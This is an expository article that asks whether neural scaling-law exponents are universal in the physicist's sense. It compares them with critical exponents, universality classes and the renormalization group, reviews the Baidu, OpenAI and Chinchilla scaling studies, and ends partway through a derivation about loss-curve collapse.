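# Are neural scaling-law exponents universal? The comparison with critical exponents in physics

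## Critical exponents, universality classes and neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the computation used to train it. The core of the formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in network size, for example, reduces the error by the same factor. Experiments between 2017 and 2020 found nearly the same exponent for networks of quite different design. Similarly, near certain phase transitions, a magnet and a fluid follow power laws with the same exponents, although they have almost nothing else in common. Physicists call this universality, and some researchers now use the word for neural networks too. Whether it fits depends on what universality requires, which physicists define fairly precisely.

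### The neural scaling law

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers (Lee, Lee and Yi, 2024, *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks*). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the loss is usually an average over predictions of the next piece of text, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the text that actually came next. A network's architecture specifies what kinds of layers it has, how many, how wide, and how they connect. Today's language models use an architecture called the Transformer.

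Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, write the law in a general form:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^alpha

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute (the total arithmetic done in training), and the formula applies when x is the bottleneck. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the value that the loss approaches at unlimited scale. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model could remove. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large network could model the data exactly. The loss above L∞ is the reducible loss. The power alpha is the scaling exponent and is unrelated to the physicists' alpha discussed below.

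On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line whose slope is set by the scaling exponent. The coefficient, here x₀^alpha, moves the line up or down. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in x removes about 21% of the reducible loss; with an exponent of 1/3, it removes about 54%. Halving the coefficient has the same effect as a 1,024-fold increase in x in the first case and an eightfold increase in the second. The irreducible loss also has to be fitted, and an error in it bends the line and shifts the apparent exponent. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss for language.

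### Critical exponents in a magnet and in a fluid

Heat a magnet and its magnetization M falls, reaching zero smoothly at a critical temperature Tc. Just below that temperature

M ∝ (Tc − T)^beta

and beta is a critical exponent. The correlation length, roughly the distance over which one atomic magnet still influences another, grows without limit as the temperature approaches Tc, in proportion to |T − Tc|^(−nu). The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a weak field, diverges in the same way with an exponent gamma, and the specific heat with an exponent alpha.

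The standard description of such a magnet is the Ising model, a lattice of spins that point either up or down, where neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. In two dimensions it has an exact solution: beta is 1/8, gamma is 7/4, nu is 1, and alpha is 0 (the specific heat diverges only as a logarithm). In three dimensions the exponents are known only numerically. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, used consistency conditions on the critical state to exclude all but a tiny range of values. They found nu = 0.62997097, uncertain only in the last two digits, and a similarly precise value for eta, the exponent that describes how correlations fade with distance at Tc. These two values imply beta ≈ 0.3264, gamma ≈ 1.2371 and alpha ≈ 0.1101.

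Water also has a critical point, at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and the density difference between them vanishes there as the magnetization does in a magnet. The exponents are those of the three-dimensional Ising model. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists laboratory values for beta of 0.324 and 0.341 in simple fluids and 0.327 in a mixture of two liquids. The agreement is imperfect, since the two simple-fluid values differ by more than their stated errors of 0.002, and one listed value of gamma, 1.09, is far from the Ising value. Still, most of the numbers are similar even though the materials are very different.

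A universality class is a set of systems that share the same critical exponents. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) puts fluids, binary alloys and magnets with a single preferred axis in one class, and superfluid helium and magnets without a preferred axis in others. In ordinary cases, the exponents depend on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that orders (whether it can point only up or down, or in any direction), and the range of the interaction. The chemistry, the lattice and the strength of the forces set the critical temperature and the coefficients, but do not affect the exponents.

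The coefficients are also partly constrained. For pure fluids, Garrabos notes in *Phenomenological Scale Factors for the Liquid-Vapor Critical Transition of Pure Fluids* that only two system-dependent numbers remain, which theory cannot supply; certain ratios of coefficients are universal. Liquid helium allows a strict test because it becomes superfluid at a different temperature for each pressure, which gives experimenters a line of transitions to measure. As *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (2014) explains, the theory requires the exponents and the ratios to be the same at every pressure. The experiments agreed with the theory.

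### Why the details drop out

The renormalization group explains this. Starting with a lattice of spins near Tc, we group the spins into blocks b sites wide and replace each block with a single spin, for instance by majority vote. This step, called coarse-graining, discards all detail finer than a block. We then shrink all lengths by a factor of b to restore the original spacing. The result is again a lattice of spins, with somewhat different interactions. Repeating these steps traces a path through what *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes as a space of theories.

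Each step divides the correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, by b. At Tc that length is infinite and stays infinite, and repeated steps typically lead to a fixed point, a model that the step leaves unchanged. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by b^y, where y depends on the kind of deviation. Physicists call a deviation relevant if y is positive and it grows, irrelevant if y is negative and it shrinks, and marginal if y is zero. With b = 2, ten steps multiply a deviation with y = 1 by 1,024 and divide one with y = −1 by the same number. Nearly all the microscopic differences between a magnet and a fluid are irrelevant in this sense. In the Ising class, only temperature and magnetic field are relevant.

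The exponents follow from the two relevant values of y, one for temperature (y_t) and one for the field (y_h). A step multiplies the distance from Tc by b^(y_t) and divides the correlation length by b, and the only power law that respects both has nu = 1/y_t. Similar reasoning in d dimensions gives

alpha = 2 − d/y_t,  beta = (d − y_h)/y_t,  gamma = (2y_h − d)/y_t

The material determines where the renormalization-group path starts, so it affects Tc and the coefficients but not the exponents y_t and y_h, which are properties of the fixed point.

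Alpha, beta and gamma depend on only two numbers, so they cannot be independent. In the sum alpha + 2 beta + gamma, everything cancels except the 2. The resulting equation, alpha + 2 beta + gamma = 2, is called the Rushbrooke relation and is an example of a scaling relation. The two-dimensional Ising values satisfy it, since 0 + 2 × 1/8 + 7/4 = 2. The three-dimensional values above also satisfy it, but they don't test it because they were derived using scaling relations. Experiments on liquid mixtures do test it. *Improved high-temperature expansion* lists separately measured values of 0.104 for alpha, 0.327 for beta and 1.233 for gamma. These give 1.991, which agrees with 2 within the combined error of about 0.015.

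The same theory also constrains whole curves. Near Tc, a plot of magnetization against field gives a different curve at each temperature. Dividing the magnetization by |T − Tc|^beta and the field by |T − Tc|^(beta + gamma) brings these curves together into one for temperatures below Tc and one for temperatures above. Physicists call this data collapse, and it fails if the exponents are wrong.

### Six claims about networks

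To say that neural scaling exponents are universal in the physicist's sense is to make at least six claims, and they could fail separately.

1. Networks that differ in detail share a scaling exponent.
2. The details move only the coefficients.
3. A short list of properties fixes the class, so that one can say in advance which changes will alter the exponent.
4. Scaling relations tie together exponents that were measured separately.
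5. Loss curves from different networks collapse onto one curve after rescaling.
6. A theory with a fixed point explains all this.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) defines a class of scaling laws by a set of fixed exponents, with changes in architecture or data affecting only the coefficients. It presents this as a hypothesis that still needs to be verified.

Some scaling relations are easy to obtain, so they need careful interpretation. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of two power laws, one in the number of parameters and one in the amount of data, each falling with an exponent of 1/3. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the best split of a compute budget keeps the two terms in a constant ratio. Parameters and data then each grow as the square root of compute, and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/6. Liu and Gore derive this result. It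 is a true relation between exponents, but adding any two power laws would give one of the same kind, whether or not there is a fixed point. Confirming it supports the additive formula but is only weak evidence of universality.

The claim about a fixed point faces a more basic difficulty, because coarse-graining has no obvious equivalent in a neural network. Coarse-graining a magnet means merging neighbouring spins, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* that neurons in a hidden layer have no positions and can be swapped freely. A training run also has no agreed counterpart to temperature or magnetic field. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) likewise find no standard notion of "scale" in data or models, though both groups construct one.

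### A power law is not enough

Neural networks are not necessarily critical just because they show power laws, as critical systems do. Random walks also produce power laws, and so does random typing, where the frequencies of the resulting "words" follow one. These are power-law distributions, which give how often an event of a given size occurs, whereas a scaling law is a relation between two quantities. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) draws this distinction. But power-law relations are common outside phase transitions too. *Colloquium* (2017) gives the example of allometric laws, which connect different measurements of an animal's body.

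Neuroscientists have already had this argument, over whether the brain sits near a critical point. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a standard network of spiking neurons well away from any transition. Bursts of activity still had power-law sizes and durations, with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, close to the values 3/2 and 2 that researchers had taken as signs of criticality. The average shapes of the bursts also collapsed onto one curve. But the network violated a scaling relation expected at criticality, which predicted that burst size should grow with duration to the power 2.64, whereas the simulation gave 1.50. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, argue that this relation follows from scale invariance alone, and cite non-critical models that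 satisfy it. Violating the relation is therefore evidence against criticality, but satisfying it or finding a collapse does not establish the mechanism.

Another difference is that a critical power law describes the approach to a particular temperature, which an experimenter can go past, whereas a neural scaling law describes the approach to infinite size, which can't be passed. The closest thing in physics is finite-size scaling. When a magnet is held exactly at its critical temperature, Tc, its typical magnetization falls as a power of the sample's width, with exponent 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model. But even this requires someone to set the temperature, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent setting would be for a neural network.

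Shared exponents can arise without a phase transition. The error of an average falls as the inverse square root of the number of independent measurements for any distribution with finite variance, and the distribution affects only the coefficient. This example satisfies the first three claims, but it is not a critical phenomenon.

### Exponents that vary continuously

An exponent that changed with the data would count against universality on Liu and Gore's definition. The standard in physics is looser, because some well-understood physical systems have exponents that vary continuously.

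One is the Ising model with long-range forces, in which every spin acts on every other with a strength that falls with distance r as 1/r^(d+s). Behan, Rastelli and colleagues (2017), in *Long-range critical exponents near the short-range crossover*, describe three regimes. For small s the exponents take the simple values of mean-field theory, which ignores fluctuations. For large s the forces are effectively short-ranged and the ordinary Ising exponents return. In between, the exponents depend on s. Luijten and Blöte, in *The boundary between long-range and short-range critical behavior*, simulated the two-dimensional case on lattices up to 1,000 spins wide:

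| Decay parameter s | Critical coupling | Exponent eta |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.1150 | 0.798 ± 0.018 |
| 1.40 | 0.1253 | 0.616 ± 0.010 |
| 1.60 | 0.1334 | 0.410 ± 0.024 |
| 2.25 | 0.1428 | 0.248 ± 0.012 |
| 2.50 | 0.1404 | 0.246 ± 0.008 |
| 3.00 | 0.1293 | 0.248 ± 0.008 |

In the lower half of the table, the critical coupling changes by about a tenth while eta stays at the Ising value of 1/4, as in ordinary universality. In the upper half, eta follows the prediction 2 − s. Physicists still regard this as universality, with s labelling a family of classes, because at a given s the other details do not affect the exponents. *Upper and Lower Critical Decay Exponents of Ising Ferromagnets with Long-range Interaction* (2016) notes that changing s can be read as continuously changing the system's effective dimension. This dimension can be fractional, and in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality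 Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) computed Ising exponents for fractional dimensions between three and four.

The Ashkin–Teller model is a harder case, since neither the dimension nor the range of the forces changes. It consists of two Ising layers on one square lattice, joined by an interaction between pairs of spins in one layer and pairs in the other. The exponents vary with the strength of this coupling. *Hidden superuniversality in systems with continuous variation of critical exponents* (Mukherjee and Mohanty, 2023) gives the exact formulas for the magnetic transition: alpha = 2(1 − nu), beta = nu/8 and gamma = 7nu/4. With no coupling, nu is 1 and these are the Ising values. Where the coupling between the layers equals the coupling within them, nu is 2/3, and the others become 2/3, 1/12 and 7/6. The Rushbrooke sum is 2 at both points and everywhere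 between them. In the paper's simulations, curves for five different couplings collapsed onto one another. The scaling relation and the collapse therefore hold even though the model lacks a shared exponent, the most obvious sign of universality.

The renormalization group can also explain this. The coupling between the layers is marginal, neither growing nor dying away, and according to *Universal ratios along a line of critical points. The Ashkin-Teller model*, it turns the single fixed point into a line of fixed points. Such behaviour requires special conditions. Giuliani and Mastropietro proved in *Anomalous universality in the Anisotropic Ashkin-Teller model* that, for weak coupling, the specific heat keeps its Ising exponent unless the two layers are identical.

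A scaling exponent that differs between datasets therefore does not by itself refute universality, because data might play the role that dimension plays in a magnet. For instance, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for dataset size from two measured statistics of the text. But a physicist can count the dimensions of a lattice before measuring any exponent. Anyone who holds that data fixes the class similarly has to name the relevant property of the data, measure it independently of the scaling curves it is meant to explain, and show that different architectures agree when it is held constant. Otherwise, each dataset could be assigned its own class, and the claim would fit any result.

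## What the first three studies measured

The claim that networks of different designs share a scaling exponent goes back mainly to a study at the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Most of the exponents they measured lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

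### Error against training data

For each task, the Baidu group shuffled a large training set and took random shards of it, each about twice the size of the last. On each shard they trained many versions of a network, varying the number and width of its layers and usually the training settings too. They kept the version with the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. They then fitted a power law to the lowest errors at each data size, without a floor because none of the real tasks had reached the point where error levels off.

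This procedure strongly affects the exponent. When the group trained translation networks of one fixed size on every shard, the error leveled off. The error above a fitted floor had an exponent of 0.360 for networks with 17 million parameters and 0.300 for those with 48 million, while the curve through the best networks had an exponent of 0.128. Exponents are therefore comparable only between studies that choose network sizes in the same way.

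The table below gives the exponents for the best networks. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks both read text one item at a time and carry a memory forward, but they update that memory differently. ResNets are image networks with connections that let signals skip layers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are two methods for adjusting the parameters during training. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

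| Task | Networks | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTMs with 2 and 4 layers; recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.0656 |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network, trained with SGD | Loss | 0.0936 |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network, trained with Adam | Loss | 0.0954 |
| Translation | LSTM | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2; attention-based network | Wrong characters | 0.299 |
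| Image classification | ResNets | Top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Image classification | ResNets | Top-5 error | 0.488 |

Hestness and colleagues compared architectures only for word models and speech. They report an exponent of 0.0656, give or take 1%, for all three word models, although their appendix lists 0.066 for the LSTMs and 0.070 for the highway network. Over the 400-fold range of data they used, a gap of 0.004 would change the ratio between the two losses by only about 2%. The two speech networks encode sound and produce text in quite different ways, but their exponents agree more closely, at 0.299 and 0.296. Translation had a single architecture, and the image curve mixes ResNets of many depths, so neither tests whether the exponent depends on architecture. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) partly filled the gap for images by testing 19 architectures on five datasets. The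 exponents clustered by dataset, except for those of fully connected networks.

One exponent in the study did change with the architecture and optimizer. The size of the best network grows as a power of the amount of data. For word models, that power was 0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and the highway network but 0.78 for the four-layer LSTM. For character models, it was 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam. In physics, a universality class fixes all the critical exponents, so this variation is evidence against a strict reading of the comparison. It may be weak evidence, since the best size is hard to locate when many sizes do almost equally well.

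The exponent for images depended on the measure of error, even though the networks and pictures were the same. This difference does not by itself rule out universality, because the magnetization and susceptibility of a single magnet also have different exponents, which scaling relations connect. But Hestness and colleagues had no such relation between their two image exponents, 0.309 and 0.488, so for now any claim of universality has to specify the measure of error.

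The word and character results are harder to explain by the data, because both sets of models were trained on the same text, the Billion Word dataset. If the data determines the exponent, "the data" must include how the text is divided up and what the network predicts. The two tasks also differed in that the word models had a vocabulary of only the 10,000 most frequent words, while the character models saw at most 150 characters of a sequence.

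Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimizers lower the error without changing the exponent, which they described as "probably dependent on aspects of the problem domain or data distribution". But two years later, in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) wrote that both the coefficient and the exponent might depend on the architecture. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, noted the lack of statistical tests and of comparisons with other formulas, and considered power laws only a good candidate.

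### What a lower coefficient is worth

Adam lowered the character models' loss by about 5% compared with SGD and left the exponent almost unchanged. Suppose the exponent is exactly 0.095 for both. To get the same 5% from more data, one has to multiply the data by a factor k for which

k^(−0.095) = 0.95, so k = 0.95^(−1/0.095) ≈ 1.7

This equation does not include the starting amount of data, so SGD with 17 million characters would match Adam with 10 million, and SGD with 17 billion would match Adam with 10 billion. The ratio does depend on the exponent. In speech, where the exponent is 0.299, only about 1.2 times as much data would give the same 5% reduction in error.

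A better exponent would be a different kind of improvement, because its benefit grows with the amount of data. Suppose two methods start with the same loss, but one has an exponent of 0.095 and the other 0.105. After a thousandfold increase in data, the first method would need 2.1 times as much data as the second to match its loss, and after a millionfold increase, 4.3 times as much. So it matters in practice whether design changes can alter the exponent. This calculation assumes a pure power law. If the loss had a floor, an advantage of a constant 5% of the total loss would be a growing share of the reducible loss, and so would be worth more and more data.

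### Transformers of different shapes

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to Transformers and to language alone. At OpenAI they trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token (a word or piece of a word) and its position into numbers. They reported three scaling exponents, all without a floor:

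- 0.076 for parameters, from networks of many shapes that they trained close to convergence on the full dataset
- 0.095 for data, from a network of one shape that they trained on subsets until the test loss stopped falling
- 0.050 for compute, from the best network size at each budget, after a correction for inefficient batch sizes (the batch size is the amount of text the network processes between adjustments of its parameters)

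The data exponent came from a single network shape, so it provides no evidence about the effect of architecture. It happens to be almost the same as the Baidu group's 0.0954 for character models, but the two studies used different text, units of prediction and networks. It is also less precise than it looks, because a joint fit to parameters and data gave 0.103 instead of 0.095.

Kaplan and colleagues tested how much the shape of a Transformer matters by varying its depth and width while holding the number of parameters fixed. Varying the aspect ratio 40-fold changed the loss by a few percent. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Liu and Gore point out that a generally weak effect of shape is expected near a flat optimum in the aspect ratio.

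The test shows that the loss is insensitive to shape, but it doesn't show that the exponent is the same for every shape. It compares losses at one size, whereas the exponent describes how loss changes with size. Two families of networks with exponents of 0.076 and 0.086 could have equal losses at one billion parameters and still differ by only about 2% at ten billion. Conversely, two families could have the same exponent and losses that differ by 30% at every size, just as two materials in one universality class can have different coefficients. Comparing exponents requires a separate fit for each shape over a range of sizes.

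Kaplan and colleagues came closest to this with a plot of networks of different depths, from very small ones to more than a billion parameters. The points fell on a single trend, except for networks with fewer than two layers or extreme depth-to-width ratios. The exponents for different depths therefore cannot differ much, although the group fitted one exponent to all the networks rather than one for each depth. The single trend also depends on leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. When they are included, the loss appears to depend strongly on depth.

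The group also trained LSTMs of various sizes on the same text. The LSTMs matched the Transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. Such an experiment could be used to compare the exponents of two very different architectures, but the paper discusses only the gap in loss and gives no exponent for the LSTMs.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the coefficients have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. They expected a change of tokens to multiply the whole loss by a constant, which would leave the exponent unchanged. The Baidu results for words and characters don't fit this expectation, though the restricted vocabulary may explain why. Hestness and colleagues said that improvements shift the curve. In their experiments the coefficient also depended on how good the network and the optimizer were, so it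 had a practical meaning, as the example with Adam shows.

### A compute exponent from three others

Kaplan and colleagues also derived a relation between exponents. They fitted the loss during training as the sum of a power law in the number of parameters (exponent 0.077) and one in the number of training steps (exponent 0.76). In a separate fit, the largest batch size that still uses compute efficiently grows as the loss falls, in proportion to loss^(−1/0.21). Compute is proportional to the product of parameters, steps and batch size.

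At the best split of a compute budget, the two terms of the loss stay in a fixed ratio. Parameters then grow as loss^(−1/0.077) and steps as loss^(−1/0.76). Multiplying these by the batch size adds the powers, so the exponent for compute satisfies

1/alpha_compute = 1/alpha_parameters + 1/alpha_steps + 1/alpha_batch

These values give about 0.052. The paper prints 0.054 in its main text and 0.052 in an appendix, and the direct fit gave 0.050.

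The formula resembles the Rushbrooke relation, alpha + 2 beta + gamma = 2. Physicists derived four such relations in the 1960s, according to *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024). When all four hold, only two of the six standard critical exponents are independent, according to *Exponent relations at quantum phase transitions, with applications to metallic quantum ferromagnets* (2015). But the physical relations connect quantities that experimenters can measure separately. For example, *Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition* (2026) obtained beta, gamma and nu from three different observables, compared 2 beta + gamma with 3 nu, and checked that the two sides were not correlated in the data.

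Compute, by contrast, is defined as the product of the other three quantities, so the formula for its exponent follows by algebra, like the simpler relation in the previous section. The agreement between 0.052 and 0.050 is good evidence for the fitted formula. A better test of universality would be to measure all four exponents again for a different architecture and see whether each has the same value as before.

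Another pair of the fitted laws cannot both hold indefinitely. Under compute-efficient training, the amount of data grows only as compute to the power 0.26. The data law then limits the exponent at which loss falls with compute to about 0.03, but the fitted exponent in the compute law is 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, so at least one must fail by then. The exponents of a critical point, by contrast, must remain consistent all the way to the critical temperature.

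Kaplan and colleagues also produced a data collapse. They measured overfitting as the fraction by which a limited dataset raises the loss, and found that it depended almost entirely on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They called this the "universality of overfitting". *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares collapses in machine learning with the magnetization curves of Ising lattices of different sizes. The parallel is fair, since both put results from different sizes of one kind of system on a single curve, but it does not establish that different kinds of network share a curve.

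Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their relations might be analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a dilute gas whatever its molecules are. They hoped for a theory that would supply "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". The gas law is universal for a different reason from critical exponents. It holds because molecules far apart hardly affect one another, and even its constant is the same for every gas. Critical exponents come from interactions that matter at all distances, and the coefficients that accompany them vary from one material to another. Kaplan and colleagues also said they did not know which of their results depended on language and which were universal.

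### One architecture on many kinds of data

Henighan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, took up this question later in 2020. They trained Transformers to predict video, images pixel by pixel, and answers to computer-generated mathematics problems, and took the figures for language from earlier work. They used one architecture throughout, so their study tests the effect of the data but not of architecture.

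The table gives their exponents for parameters and compute, followed by the exponent with which the best model size grows with the compute budget. The "expected" column is the compute exponent divided by the parameter exponent. It should equal the measured value in the last column if Kaplan and colleagues' reasoning is right.

| Data | Parameters | Compute | Optimal size, expected | Optimal size, measured |
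|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

The parameter exponent clearly depends on the data. The three image resolutions give the most useful comparison, because the researchers used photographs from the same collection and changed only how far they shrank them. The exponent fell from 0.24 to 0.13 as the resolution rose. Controlled changes like this could eventually identify which property of the data matters, as changing the range of the forces does for a magnet. But resolution is only a proxy for that property, and the study measured nothing about the images that would predict 0.24 or 0.13 in advance.

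The exponent for language is harder to compare with the others. Its fit has no floor, unlike those for images, video and mathematics, and leaving out a floor can bias the exponent. Image and mathematics models also did best with an aspect ratio of about 5, at most a tenth of the best ratio for language, so the researchers made them deeper and narrower than the language models. The models for images, video and mathematics were nearly identical except in the length of input they could take.

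Henighan and colleagues found the same form of law, a power law plus a constant, in every domain they studied. A shared form is a much weaker finding than a shared exponent, since magnets in different universality classes also follow power laws, but with different exponents. Even the power-law form did not hold for every trend. The loss falls as a power law with position in the sequence in language and video but not in images, and the group described such trends as "not universal".

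They used the phrase "nearly universal" only for the exponent of the optimal model size, which, to their surprise, was close to 0.7 in every domain. This exponent can stay the same while the others change. If the loss is the sum of a power law in parameters, with exponent p, and a power law in data, with exponent q, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power q/(p + q). Doubling both p and q does not change q/(p + q). A shared value near 0.7 would therefore mean only that the ratio of p to q is roughly the same for each kind of data.

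The table gives some reason to doubt even that, because the expected and measured values agree fairly well only for language and for 16 × 16 images. For mathematics the expected value is above 1, which would mean that the best model's size grows faster than the compute used to train it. Henighan and colleagues warned that an extra penalty on large parameters may have distorted the compute fit in that case, and the separately fitted floors may account for part of the other discrepancies. Using data from later language models, Liu and Gore find an exponent of about 0.5 rather than 0.7.

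## Later tests: can architecture or training change the exponent?

Between 2020 and 2022, the estimated exponent for the optimal model size fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, mostly because researchers measured it differently. Comparisons between architectures should therefore account for how much the fitting method alone can change an exponent.

### How a fit can distort an exponent

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final losses of their training runs as

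L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^p + B/D^q

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is often called the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, refitted it to the group's runs on C4, a collection of web text, and assumed that p and q are equal. With unlimited data, their fit becomes

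L(N) = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353

The loss is then 2.66 at 10^8 parameters and 2.02 at 10^10. A pure power law through these two points, with no floor, has an exponent of 0.059. The constants usually quoted for the original fit, 1.69, 406.4 and 0.34, give 0.062. The slope of the total loss on a log-log plot equals the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. Here the slope falls from 0.104 at the smaller size to 0.027 at the larger. So the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted without a floor doesn't contradict a value near 0.35.

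Leaving out the floor can also make a difference in coefficients look like a difference in exponents. If a second network has the same floor and exponent but half the coefficient, its apparent exponent between the same two sizes is 0.033 instead of 0.059. It therefore seems to scale worse, even though its loss is lower at every size.

Fitting a floor helps, but it doesn't guarantee the right exponents. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The formula matched the full set of runs well, including the largest. But when fitted only to lower-compute runs, it poorly predicted the losses of runs with up to 50 times the compute, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

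### Why 0.7 became 0.5

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for optimal model size, q/(p + q), in three ways. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists 0.50 and 0.49 for two of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives about 0.45 for the fitted formula. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73, a large difference in practice. If compute increases a thousandfold, the optimal network becomes 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73 and 32 times larger with 0.50. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

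The review attributes the earlier estimate to Kaplan and colleagues' use of losses from early in training, which favoured large networks trained for few steps. Two studies from 2024 point to other causes. Porian and colleagues reproduced the higher exponent, then removed the discrepancy by counting the computation in the last layer, shortening the initial phase in which the learning rate (the size of the training steps) rises, and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size. Pearce and Song attributed much of the gap to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, combined with the networks' small size.

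A short calculation shows how the choice of which parameters to count can have such an effect. Suppose the loss depends on all the parameters, including embeddings. At a fixed aspect ratio, the embeddings grow in proportion to the width and the other parameters as its cube. In a very small network, most parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count that Kaplan and colleagues used. In terms of that count, the exponent p becomes p/3, and the optimal size grows as compute to the power q/(p/3 + q). If p equals q, this power is 3/4 for very small networks and 1/2 for large ones, where the embeddings hardly matter. A fit to small and medium networks gives a power in between.

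The allocation exponent is thus easy to get wrong by 0.2, and even an accurate measurement of it determines only the ratio of p to q. When the exponent is 0.5, p and q are equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the optimal number of tokens per parameter then stays constant as compute grows.

### Changes that seem to affect only the coefficient

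Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in machine translation by comparing a standard Transformer with a Transformer–LSTM hybrid and a Transformer without a separate encoder, and by adding noise to the training text. These changes hardly affected the exponent for data, but replacing human translations with machine-made ones made it worse. Their result therefore supports invariance under changes of architecture more than under changes of data. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, lists the study among several in which interventions left the exponent stable.

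Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of predicting the next one, are a larger change of method but give weaker evidence. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* finds allocation exponents of about 0.5 for both model size and data, as for ordinary language models. It recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues did, so the coefficients clearly differ. The shared 0.5 implies only that p and q are nearly equal to each other within each type of model, and their values could still differ between the two types.

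Optimizers, too, have been thought to change the coefficient of a scaling law but not its exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Muon, a newer optimizer, was about 40% more compute-efficient than AdamW, a variant of Adam, at every scale, which would be a change in the coefficient. In the paper's own experiments, Muon also has a roughly constant advantage over Adam when only the width of the network grows. When depth and width grow together, that advantage shrinks with scale, so the optimizer seems to affect the exponent too.

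Wang describes how Volkova and colleagues fixed the Chinchilla exponents at the values for AdamW and fitted only a rescaling of resources for each of the other optimizers, which made extrapolation more stable. That stability is a good reason to use shared exponents when data are scarce, but it isn't strong evidence that the exponents are equal, because a fit with fewer free parameters is usually more stable even when the constraint is slightly wrong.

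Collapsing the training curves could be a more direct test. In the 2025 scaling-collapse study mentioned earlier, Qiu and colleagues rescaled each curve so that compute and reducible loss both equalled 1 at the end of training. Curves from networks of different sizes then nearly coincided, as long as the training settings scaled well with size. They saw this in more than one architecture, but each time they compared only different sizes of the same architecture.

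The Chinchilla formula alone can produce such a collapse. At the best split of compute, the parameter term and the data term of the loss are in the ratio q to p. If the formula also holds during training, a network that has processed a fraction x of its tokens has a rescaled loss of

(q + p x^(−q)) / (p + q)

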